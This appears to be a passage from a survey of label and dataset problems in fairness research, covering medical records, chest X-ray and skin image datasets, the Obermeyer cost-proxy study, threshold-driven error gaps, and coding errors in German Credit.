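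Researchers treat the ten visits as a sign that a person needs care, and an insurer might use a model trained on them to decide whom to offer extra support. But the survey counts the visits people made, so someone who is ill but cannot take time off work or find a doctor may have three visits and a negative label. Rahman and colleagues trained an ordinary model on this label, and its accuracy was 86.6%. Its average predicted probability of high use was about half as large for non-White people as for White people. The data cannot show how much of that gap reflects better health and how much reflects worse access to doctors.

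The Diabetes 130-US Hospitals dataset includes only hospital stays of one to fourteen days in which a patient with diabetes had laboratory tests and received medication, so it leaves out people with diabetes who were never hospitalized for it. Lu and Xu (2026), in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, count 76,099 records of White patients, 19,210 of African American patients, 2,037 of Hispanic patients and 641 of Asian patients. At a readmission rate of about 11%, the Asian group would have around 70 readmissions before any split into training and test data. Lu and Xu report that their method cut two common fairness gaps by more than a quarter on average, but a gap measured on so few readmissions can change a lot by chance.

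Readmission within 30 days is used as a sign that an illness recurred or that the hospital had not treated it properly. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which examines the labels of many fairness datasets, calls it a fairly reasonable proxy. A patient who falls ill again but stays at home gets the same label as one who recovered, and so does a patient who dies at home within the 30 days. The label also mixes good and bad outcomes, since a quick return may mean that the first treatment failed or that the patient could get help when it was needed.

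### Errors in recorded race

Tan and colleagues describe race in both MIMIC-IV and eICU as self-reported, but it may not always be. The Boston hospital documents race and ethnicity separately at each admission, and *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) found that the entries for one patient can conflict. Patients sometimes change their own answer, but staff may also guess, as they did at the Kansas City hospital that Cowden and colleagues studied.

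Researchers need a rule to settle such conflicts, and their choice affects which group a patient is placed in. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* used each patient's most frequent entry. Another large study, discussed below, counted anyone who had ever identified as Black as Black. A patient whose three admissions read White, White and Black would be White under the first rule and Black under the second. Hospital records tend to miss members of minority groups more often than they wrongly include others, so the second rule probably recovers some of the people the first one misses. Neither rule can identify a Black patient whom staff recorded as White every time.

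The categories are also untidy. In MIMIC-III, the older version of the database, one field, "ethnicity", mixes race with region of origin, as in "Asian – Vietnamese". It also contains entries such as "unable to obtain" and "patient declined to answer". *See Me, Believe Me* (2024), a study of the words doctors use about patients, removed these entries along with "other" and "multi-race", because none corresponds to one race.

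Removing them is reasonable for that purpose but risky when the label is death. Staff may be unable to get an answer because the patient is unconscious, and unconscious patients die more often. This might explain why the "Other" group in the study by Al Noman and colleagues had the highest death rate, if some patients without a known race ended up in it. In the MIMIC-IV sample used by Tan and colleagues, "Other" made up 14% of emergency admissions but 43% of urgent ones, which the hospital records as a separate category. A difference in how staff fill in the form seems a more likely explanation than such a large difference in ancestry between the two kinds of admission. A fairness gap between White and "Other" patients in MIMIC could then partly reflect whether patients were able to answer questions.

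### Diagnoses that need a test

A hospital can record a diagnosis only after somebody has looked for the disease. If a model's label is "has kidney disease", an untested patient is labelled negative even if they have it. This is a case of selective labels, where outcomes are known only for people who received a certain decision. Here, the missing outcomes are also recorded as if the patients were healthy.

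The heart scans that accompany MIMIC-IV cover 4,579 patients from 2017 to 2019 and come without labels. A researcher who wants to predict faulty heart valves can derive labels from the scans, but this limits the study to an unusual group, the patients whose doctors ordered a scan. Diagnosis codes would cover all patients but give less accurate labels, because a person with a faulty valve and no scan will probably be counted as healthy.

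Whether this harms one group more than another depends on who gets tested. The Diabetes 130 data cannot show this, because they include only stays with laboratory tests. Most hospital records cannot show it either, since they list the tests doctors ordered, not those they should have ordered. How often people see a doctor is an indirect sign, and the study that has done most to make label bias in medicine a public issue provides some evidence on it.

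### Cost as a stand-in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems used to find patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers had the tool's inputs and scores, the label its maker had trained it on, and data on the patients' later health.

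The study covered all primary care patients on certain insurance contracts at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The main comparison was between 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as White. Each year the tool used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to give every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

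The researchers then asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. Formally, if R is the score and H is a measure of health, the tool is unbiased on that measure when

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

that is, when average health at each score is the same in both groups. It was not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory values and blood pressure agreed with the diagnoses: at equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, anaemia, kidney function, cholesterol and blood pressure.

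The researchers ran a simulation to see how this affected places on the programme. They compared the lowest-risk White patient above the cut-off with the highest-risk Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those picked automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

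The cause was the label the tool was trained to predict, which was the cost of a patient's care in the coming year. The tool predicted this well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An audit of only the scores and costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost made them look healthier than they were. The paper suggests two explanations for the lower spending. Poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and some Black patients have less trust in the health system or receive different treatment from it.

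Predicting cost was an understandable choice because costs are easy to find in insurance claims, sicker people cost more, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. The researchers tested how much the choice of label matters by training three models in the same way on the same patients, each with a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
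|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Compared with the cost model, the model trained on illness selected patients who accounted for somewhat less of the spending and more of the illness, and nearly twice as many of them were Black. None of the three models used race. Doctors' decisions corrected only a little of the bias. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black, against 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

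The maker of the tool repeated the analysis on data from 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left everything else unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

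The weak point in this argument is that a count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. A hospital wants to know who would benefit most from the programme, and the study relies on the industry's assumption that the sickest people would. The count also depends on patients seeing a doctor. Black patients in the sample made 4.31 outpatient visits a year and White patients 4.94, so Black patients had fewer chances to be diagnosed. If that left more of their illnesses undiagnosed, the true gap in health would be larger than the measured one, which would strengthen the conclusion.

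The visit counts also raise a concern about MEPS. With emergency visits included, Black patients in this hospital averaged 4.66 visits a year and White patients 5.13, although Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.2. A label that counts visits would have ranked the sicker group as needing slightly less care. MEPS covers a different population, and its label may reflect need more accurately there, but researchers who use it should first check it against the survey's health questions.

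### The synthetic copy

The original patient records are private, so Obermeyer and colleagues released their code and an artificial dataset. They made the dataset with synthpop, a program that generates new records while preserving the statistical relationships between columns. The dataset includes race, sex, age, costs and measures of health. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) judges it good enough to reproduce the original study's main results. It is less suitable for studying small groups or unusual patients, because synthpop can reproduce only the patterns it has captured.

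Each record in the dataset holds both the patient's cost and their illness, so researchers can train a model on cost, the flawed label, and check it against illness, a better one. Adult and German Credit do not allow this. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* used the file to measure how often high cost and high illness disagree, and found that the error rates differed substantially between patients who had joined the care programme and those who had not, so a correction that assumes one error rate for everybody would be inaccurate here.

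*Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) used the same data and found that making predictions fair with respect to cost left them unfair with respect to other measures of health. Most papers that report a smaller gap on a health dataset measure it on the same label they trained on, so the improvement may not extend to other measures.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) trained a simple and a complex model to predict future costs, then tested how well each predicted whether a patient would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It found that when only a proxy label is available, leaving out some predictors can make a model both fairer and more accurate about real need. Some features, such as how easily a person gets appointments, help predict cost for reasons unrelated to illness, and a model that includes them learns more of the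 label's bias. The usual advice to give a model every available feature is therefore unsafe when the label is a proxy.

### Questions and vignettes for language models

Language models that give medical advice need a different kind of test because they produce text instead of a score for each row of a table. Testers often use vignettes, short descriptions of a patient followed by a question such as which diagnosis is likely or whether to order a scan. They write several versions of the same case, changing only the patient's race or sex, and compare the answers. Otokiti and colleagues cite a similar 2024 evaluation by Zack and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4's diagnoses and treatment recommendations contained inaccurate stereotypes of demographic groups. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result does not show how current models behave.

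Vignettes avoid several of the faults described above. Groups can be of equal size, and each patient's race is known. Any difference between two answers must come from the changed words or from randomness in the model, which testers can measure by asking the same question repeatedly. Suppose a model recommends a scan in 120 of 200 cases when the patient is a man and in 100 when the same patient is a woman. The statistical parity difference is −0.10, and no difference in illness can explain it.

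Vignettes describe invented patients, so they have no real outcomes, such as scan results, from which a tester could calculate a true positive rate. Some question sets include answers that their author, often a doctor, considers correct. Scoring against these answers measures agreement with the author, including any bias in the author's view of what a typical patient looks like. The choice of cases also limits which biases a tester can detect. For example, a set of questions about heart attacks cannot reveal bias in the treatment of pain.

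Identical answers are not always right either. Liu and colleagues give the example of a score that uses creatinine, a blood value, to rank patients for liver transplants. Women typically have lower creatinine than men, so the same reading can mean worse kidney function in a woman. A language model that ignored the patient's sex would pass the vignette test but underestimate how ill she was. A tester therefore needs a medical reason in each case for expecting the answers to match.

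Real clinical notes are the main alternative. They are linked to recorded events, such as a death or a readmission, but they also reflect their writers' habits. *See Me, Believe Me* counted expressions in MIMIC-III notes that unfairly cast doubt on what patients had told their doctors, and compared the counts by race and sex. When a language model is tested on such notes, its input includes those expressions along with the symptoms.

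## Medical images

The labels for the largest sets of medical images also come from doctors' notes, because software extracts them from radiologists' reports. Of the 467 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 145 used images. The ISIC collection of skin images appeared in 20 papers, the CheXpert chest X-rays in 18, Fitzpatrick17k (skin) and MIMIC-CXR (chest) in 13 each, and ChestX-ray14 or its earlier version in 12. EyePACS, a set of eye photographs, appeared in five.

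The table adds DDI (skin) and FairSeg (eye), two smaller datasets built for comparing groups. The last column gives the smallest group that researchers usually compare, with groups defined by race where the dataset records it and otherwise by age or skin type. The chest figures come from counts in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and the ISIC figure comes from the test images in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026).

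| Set | Size | Origin | Labelling method | Protected attributes | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,316 images of 65,240 patients | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | Software reads reports | Sex, age; race and insurance in a later release | Black patients, 5% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 images of about 65,000 patients | Emergency patients at one Boston hospital, 2011–2016 | Software reads reports | Sex, age, race, insurance | Asian patients, 3% |
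| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 images of 30,805 patients | Research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Software reads reports | Sex, age | Over 80, 1% |
| ISIC 2019, which includes HAM10000 | 25,331 images | Mainly clinics in Austria, Australia and Spain | Biopsy for some, follow-up or expert opinion for others | Sex, age | 80 or older, 11% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,577 images | Two online dermatology atlases | Diagnosis given in the atlas | Skin type | Darkest type, 4% |
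| DDI | 656 images | Stanford clinics | Biopsy | Skin type | Two darkest types, 32% |
| EyePACS | About 88,700 images | US eye-screening network | One clinician's grade | None in the public version | Unknown |
| FairSeg | 10,000 images, one per patient | One Boston eye hospital | Software outlines, checked by clinicians | Age, sex, race, ethnicity, language, marital status | Asian patients, 9% |

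### How software labels a chest X-ray

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote a three-step program for *CheXpert* that turns each radiologist's report on a chest X-ray into 14 labels. Twelve are abnormalities, such as pneumonia or a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), one marks devices such as pacemakers, and one is "No Finding".

1. It searches the radiologist's summary for phrases from a list that specialists compiled.
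2. It sorts each mention into positive, negative or uncertain, using rules about the surrounding words. It checks for uncertainty first, then for negation, then for uncertainty again. The order matters for a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), because a negation rule would take "exclude" to mean that the lung is fine. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.
3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention marks the abnormality as present. Failing that, one uncertain mention marks it as uncertain, and a negative mention marks it as absent. If the report does not mention the abnormality, the label stays blank, and researchers usually count blanks as absent. "No Finding" applies when no abnormality is present or uncertain.

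Researchers then have to decide how to treat the "uncertain" label, which is common. In CheXpert, 2.4% of studies are positive for pneumonia and 8.3% are uncertain, so the base rate of pneumonia is 2.4% if uncertain studies count as negative and 10.8% if they count as positive. Irvin and colleagues trained models using five ways of handling these labels and tested them on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled by looking at the images. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, for three of the findings: atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid).

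| Treatment of "uncertain" | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| Count as absent | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Count as present | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Let a first model fill in a probability | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| Treat as a third category | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

No way of handling uncertain labels was best for every finding, and with 200 studies the margins of error overlap. The choice still affects fairness results. If radiologists hedge more often about one group's X-rays, counting "uncertain" as absent lowers that group's base rate more than the others'. In two 2026 papers that use MIMIC-CXR, Lotfinia and colleagues left out uncertain images, while Gupta, Stanley and colleagues counted the finding as absent (*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*). The gaps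 between groups that they report for the same finding are therefore not directly comparable.

The labelling software also makes mistakes. Irvin and colleagues used 1,000 Stanford reports, which two radiologists had read, to compare their program with the one that labelled ChestX-ray14. The ChestX-ray14 program recognised none of the statements that the heart was not enlarged, while theirs scored 0.909 out of 1 on the same task.

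In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) labeled the MIMIC-CXR reports with the CheXpert program and a second tool, and a radiologist checked 687 reports by hand. CheXpert's precision was 97% for detecting mentions of pleural effusion but only 38% for "No Finding". The second figure is low largely because the team deliberately picked reports with many abnormalities, and only 30 of the 687 truly had none. CheXpert found 26 of those 30 and wrongly gave the "No Finding" label to about 42 of the other 657, a false positive rate of about 6%. If a third of ordinary reports describe a normal chest, the same error rates would give a precision of roughly 87%.

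Neither check compared the software's accuracy between groups of patients. Even when the software reads a report correctly, its label repeats any mistake the radiologist made. CheXpert has a test set of 500 studies that five radiologists labelled from the images. This set is a better basis for an audit, but it has few patients in each group.

### Diagnosis and skin type in skin images

Doctors diagnose skin lesions by eye or by biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope. Biopsy gives the more reliable label, but doctors usually take one only when a lesion looks suspicious. A dataset built entirely from biopsies, such as DDI, therefore leaves out most of the obviously harmless lesions that a screening tool would be shown. HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 images that forms part of ISIC 2019, includes lesions diagnosed with and without a biopsy. Pathologists confirmed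 more than half of its lesions, and the rest rely on follow-up visits, expert agreement or a specialised microscope. Nearly all the cancers have biopsies, so the labels made without one apply mostly to harmless lesions.

Visual labels are a particular concern when the groups are skin types, because doctors' error rates may vary with skin type. The DDI team also tested dermatologists on its images. Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed the published results and found that all four differences between groups in the dermatologists' sensitivity or false positive rate were statistically significant. Fitzpatrick17k takes its diagnoses from two teaching atlases, so its labels depend on whoever wrote the captions, and its cases are probably more typical than those seen in a clinic.

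Skin type labels also have problems. The Fitzpatrick scale runs from I, very light skin that always burns in the sun, to VI, the darkest skin, which almost never burns. Dermatologists designed it around a patient's own account of burning and tanning, but the labels in Fitzpatrick17k come from paid annotators who had only photographs to judge by. Lighting, camera settings and redness from the disease can all change how dark the skin looks. The labels in DDI are based on better information, since dermatologists could check the type recorded at the clinic visit against photographs.

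Labelling errors between neighbouring skin types affect the smallest group most. Fitzpatrick17k has 1,533 images of type V and 635 of type VI. If annotators had mislabelled 150 type V images as type VI, nearly a quarter of the type VI group would actually be type V. Lotfinia and colleagues merged the six types into three pairs, which hides errors within a pair but also any difference between types V and VI.

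### Eye images

EyePACS is a dataset of retinal images. A clinician graded each image from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Most images show no disease, and very few show the most severe grade. The public version, from a 2015 competition, doesn't list sex, age or race. To compare groups, researchers have to obtain these attributes separately or infer them from the images, and inferring them introduces the proxy errors described earlier.

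FairSeg uses a different task, segmentation. Models trace the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the cup inside it, because a large cup can be a sign of glaucoma. Researchers compare how closely the model's outlines overlap with the labeled outlines in each group. Poor overlap does not by itself mean a missed diagnosis, since the traced cup may be slightly the wrong shape but still the right size.

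The hospital-based eye datasets include few patients from minority groups. Harvard-FairVision, a related dataset for detecting glaucoma, has 3,000 test patients, of whom 422 are Black, 244 are Asian and 104 are Hispanic.

### Missing skin tones and missing countries

Images of dark skin are scarce, and few studies report results for dark skin. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues, 2026) summarises 37 systematic reviews covering 35 public datasets, only three of which record skin tone. More than 70% of the contributors came from North America, Europe or Oceania. The ISIC archive, cited by 21 of the reviews, does not systematically record skin type. One review found that only 1 of 114 studies reported results for every skin type. Another found 22 studies in which people with darker skin made up at least 10% of the training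 data, but none of the 22 reported results by skin type.

In Fitzpatrick17k, 13.5% of the images with a recorded type show skin types V and VI. The DDI team selected light-skinned patients to match its dark-skinned ones, so DDI has 208 images of types I and II and 207 of types V and VI. With only 207 images, small differences in performance are still hard to detect. Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight models on 5,000 images from the two sets and found no significant difference in AUC by skin type. Their test would typically have missed any difference smaller than about 0.07, so a moderate gap remains possible.

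The lack of data extends to most kinds of medical imaging. In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) examined 458 tasks from 249 competitions held between 2018 and 2023. Thirty observers recorded where the data came from and what the organisers had documented. Researchers continue to use competition data to train and compare models after the contests end.

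| Region | Representation compared with its share of world population |
|---|---|
| North America | 15.9 times |
| Europe | 7.9 times |
| Asia | 0.5 times |
| South America | 0.2 times |
| Africa | 0.1 times |

Data from the United States appeared in 70% of tasks, data from China in 16% and data from Africa in 1%. The typical task used images from a single medical centre. Organisers reported the patients' sex for 30% of tasks and a full age distribution for only 5%, so for most tasks it is unclear whether women or older people are underrepresented.

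MRI is also overrepresented. It appeared in 35% of competition tasks, but older Americans have about three times as many CT scans and more than three times as many ultrasounds as MRI scans. MRI is expensive, and clinics in poorer countries rely more on ultrasound and X-ray, so a model that wins a competition may be of little use to them.

Outside the United States, PadChest has about 160,000 chest X-rays from Alicante in Spain, and VinDr-CXR has 18,000 from Hanoi. Neither includes patients' race in its public data, so nearly all published comparisons of chest models by race depend on one hospital in Boston and one in California. Group comparisons are also difficult for rare diseases. According to *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), the five rarest labels in the VinDr-CXR test set have between 3 and 19 positive images each, and three images are too few to compare even men and women.

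### The underdiagnosis findings of 2021

Much of the current debate goes back to Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained models on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14, and on all three combined (707,626 images). They then examined the "No Finding" label, for which a false positive is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy. They called the false positive rate for this label the underdiagnosis rate, because a hospital that used the model to sort patients would send these patients to the back of the queue.

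In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had an even higher rate. Among groups defined by both race and sex, the highest and lowest published rates differed by 12 points. Lotfinia and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a difference of about 2 points.

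Groups with more missed illness also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that a model that simply worked badly for a group would make more errors of both kinds, so the pattern suggested that the model selectively tended to call these patients healthy. However, among patients whom the model called healthy, the share who were ill was lower for women and younger people, because illness was less common in these groups.

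The results were the opposite for some groups in ChestX-ray14, where men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. The test set held only 37 "No Finding" images of patients over 80. The images also come from the NIH hospital, which admits only people with an illness its doctors are studying, so its patients differ from those of an ordinary hospital.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the experiment could not establish whether the models were biased. Groups in these datasets may differ in their mix of patients, in how common disease is and in how accurately radiologists labelled their images. The 2021 researchers also split each dataset at random into training and test images, so both parts contain the same kinds of labelling errors. If radiologists overlook pneumonia more often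 in women, a model that learns to do the same would agree with the test labels and score well for women. Labelling errors can therefore hide a real bias or create an apparent one. The 2021 gaps may still be harmful, but their cause needs separate evidence.

### Foundation models and the encoding of race

Many researchers now start from a foundation model, a large model already trained on a huge number of images, and adapt it to a particular task. Some of these models learn from pairs of X-rays and reports without any disease labels, so they might avoid the errors in those labels. Yang and colleagues tested one of them, CheXzero, against three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero was at least as accurate as the radiologists on three findings, but its rate of missed diagnoses differed more between groups than theirs did. The test set is small for comparing groups. If Black patients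 are as rare in it as in CheXpert as a whole, it has about 36 images of them, and fewer than 20 of Black women.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether race can be recognised from an X-ray. The radiologists did little better than guessing, but a simple classifier that used the model's internal features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models for chest, eye and skin images all contain information about age, race and sex. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found larger differences by sex and race in the features of a foundation model than in those of a model trained on CheXpert. Models may use race as a shortcut to the diagnosis, which could cause the gaps.

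Gupta and colleagues tested whether race information in a model's features makes the model unfair, using a foundation model called Rad-DINO. They kept the model fixed, added three kinds of small component that turn its features into diagnoses, and compared the results for eight findings in MIMIC-CXR. The most elaborate component raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.791 to 0.855. Race could also be predicted most accurately from this component, with an AUC of about 0.95. Yet the gaps between groups shrank for some findings and grew for others. The researchers also compared features from different layers of Rad-DINO, and the early layers held the least information about race but produced the largest gaps. Race information in a model's features and higher average accuracy are therefore both poor evidence of whether the model is fair. The study used one dataset and measured only AUC, so it could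 not detect gaps that arise when a hospital turns scores into decisions.

### How a shared threshold creates gaps

AUC measures only how well a model's scores rank ill patients above healthy ones, so two groups can have the same AUC but very different error rates at a shared threshold. Suppose that in both groups, ill patients score on average 1.5 points higher than healthy ones, and the scores of each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Patients in group B, though, score 0.3 points lower than similar patients in group A. If the hospital picks the threshold that finds 80% of the ill patients in group A, it will find only about 71% of those in group B.

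| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Ill patients flagged | 80% | 71% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 26% | 17% |

Group B has more missed illness and fewer false alarms, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found in their underserved groups. Lowering group B's threshold by 0.3 would remove the whole difference without retraining the model. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in a single model in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, with similar ROC curves for each race but different error rates at the shared threshold.

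Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the 2021 result holds more widely. They took nine public image models, including foundation models, and trained a simple classifier on each one for each of 13 chest findings, which gave 117 diagnostic models. Each had a single threshold, set to find 80% of positive cases in the validation images. In this study a positive prediction means the abnormality is present, so a false positive is a false alarm, the reverse of its meaning in the 2021 study. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant difference between racial groups.

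| Test patients | Models with a gap in AUC | Models with a gap in false positive rate | Median gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals together | 40 of 117 | 117 of 117 | 21 points |
| MIMIC-CXR only | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 12 points |
| CheXpert only | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 6 points |

As with eICU, pooling data from several hospitals can make differences between hospitals look like differences between races. Here, all the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford. Within each hospital, the gaps in AUC were no longer significant, but many gaps in false alarms remained. Gaps in false alarms also remained in 88 of the 117 models when the researchers compared only patients from the same hospital and age band with the same X-ray view.

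If the threshold explanation is right, a group with fewer false alarms will also have more missed cases. In MIMIC-CXR, the racial group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity (true positive rate) in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. In CheXpert this happened in 48 models, compared with 39 expected by chance, which is much weaker support. Among Boston patients under 40, the median model found 50% of the abnormalities in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients, and gave false alarms for 13% and 28%, respectively, of those without the abnormality. These differences appeared even though the gap in AUC was too small to detect.

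Changing the training did not help. Lotfinia and colleagues built another 299 models, some from encoders (the part that turns an image into features) trained on equal numbers of images from each race, or on reports without words for race, sex or age. The median gap in false alarms within hospitals was 9.6 points with the race-balanced images and 9.3 points with an untrained encoder. Other work suggests that the best mix of patients is hard to choose in advance. Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets* that whether training on younger or older patients worked better depended on the number of positive examples.

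Thresholds do not explain every gap, because AUC also differed significantly between age groups within the same hospital in 64 of the 117 models. Those models rank patients less accurately in some age groups. Age largely explained the gaps between insurance types. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of Medicare images and 28% of Medicaid images. When the researchers compared patients of similar age, the number of models with a significant gap in false alarms fell from 116 to 18.

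No model had a significant gap in AUC by race, but this does not establish that the models rank patients equally well across racial groups. In MIMIC-CXR the median gap was 0.060, and a gap usually had to reach about 0.082 to be significant, so the test could have missed a real difference. Bernhardt and colleagues' objection also applies here, because the labels come from the same reports, and equal AUCs against flawed labels do not prove equal accuracy against patients' true conditions.

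Lotfinia and colleagues did not test separate thresholds for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already described several problems with this approach. A small group, such as older Asian women, may have too few patients to estimate its threshold, and the number of thresholds multiplies with each added attribute. People do not always report their race consistently, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on how they filled in a form. Where the ROC curves of two groups do not cross, no pair of thresholds gives both groups the same false positive and false negative rates, and a hospital could equalise them only by deliberately making the model worse for one group.

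## Lending, credit and fraud data

Banks record whether a customer paid, so credit labels depend less on anyone's interpretation than labels taken from radiology reports. But banks can record repayment only for people they lent to, which affects most of the datasets below.

| Dataset | Origin | Period | Records | Recorded outcome and its share | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Loans from a regional bank in southern Germany | 1973–1975 | 1,000 | Late payment or default, 30% | Age; sex is not recoverable |
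| Taiwan credit card default | Credit card customers in Taiwan | April–October 2005 | 30,000 | Default in the following month, 22% | Sex, age, marital status, education |
| Bank Marketing | Telephone campaigns of a Portuguese bank | May 2008–November 2010 | 45,211 | Customer opened a term deposit, 12% | Age, marital status |
| HMDA | Mortgage applications reported by US lenders | Yearly, under a 1975 law | About 200 million | The lender's decision, share varies | Race, ethnicity, sex |
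| Bank Account Fraud | Artificial records modelled on applications to one bank | Eight months, February–September | Six files of 1 million | Fraudulent application, about 1% | Age, income, employment status |
| Romanian consumer loans | Personal loans from one Romanian bank | Not given | 21,568 | Default, 5.7% | Age, marital status |

The table lists defaults for all three loan datasets, but Le Quy and colleagues count repayment as the positive label in German Credit (70% positive) and default as the positive label in the Taiwanese data (22% positive).

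### German Credit

The 1,000 loans in German Credit probably came from Hypo Bank. Walter Häußler, who worked there, used them in the late 1970s for a doctoral thesis on automated credit decisions. The data reached the UCI repository in November 1994. Each record has 20 features, including the customer's savings, housing, job and credit history. The label is "good" if the customer paid every instalment on time. Fabris and colleagues explain that "bad" covers everything from a delayed payment to a default.

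According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the bank or a later user transformed the loan amounts in the file in a way that kept their order, but the exact transformation is unknown. A researcher can tell which of two loans was larger but not by how much, so estimates of a lender's losses based on these amounts are unreliable.

German Credit also has an artificially high share of bad loans. The extra bad loans raise precision, the share of flagged loans that are bad, but do not change the true or false positive rate, provided that the curators chose at random among the good loans and among the bad ones. A model that finds 70% of bad loans and wrongly flags 20% of good ones would have a precision of 60% on German Credit, where 30% of loans are bad, but only 16% at a bank where 5% of loans go bad. A precision gap between two groups in German Credit is therefore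 a poor guide to the gap at a real bank.

The documentation for the 1994 file contains serious mistakes. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a report on them and a corrected version of the data, called South German Credit. One mistake reversed the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. Fabris and colleagues note that such errors do not affect a model's accuracy, because the model receives the same codes whatever they are called. The errors do affect explanations of the model. A researcher who asks why a customer was refused could conclude that being German counted against them when the opposite was true. Anyone who compares foreign workers with other borrowers would also swap the two groups, and the real group of foreign workers has fewer than 50 people.

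### Why German Credit cannot show sex bias

A more damaging mistake affects a column that combines sex with marital status. The table compares the original code list (WU Vienna hosts a copy) with the corrected one.

| Share of borrowers | Original meaning | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men |
| 31.0% | Divorced, separated or married women | Single men, and women who are not single |
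| 54.8% | Single men | Married or widowed men |
| 9.2% | Married or widowed men | Single women |

Researchers who relied on the original list counted the 31% as women and everyone else as men. Le Quy and colleagues' survey did this, counting 310 women and 690 men. Under the corrected codes, the 690 "men" include 92 single women, and the 310 "women" include an unknown number of single men. The survey reported that 35.2% of women and 27.7% of men were bad customers, but both groups mix the sexes, so these rates are not reliable for either sex.

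Recoding cannot fix this, because the corrected codes establish the sex of only 598 men and 92 women, and all of these women are single while none of the men are. Comparing the two groups could not separate the effect of sex from that of marital status. The other 310 people could be of either sex, so the file could contain anywhere from 92 to about 400 women. The code list also has no category for widows.

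The correction has been slow to reach researchers. Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that still use sex as a protected attribute in German Credit, and describe such experiments as "noisy at best". The copy of the dataset in the R fairness package fairml, documented in R Documentation's *German Credit Data*, also has a gender column derived from the faulty codes.

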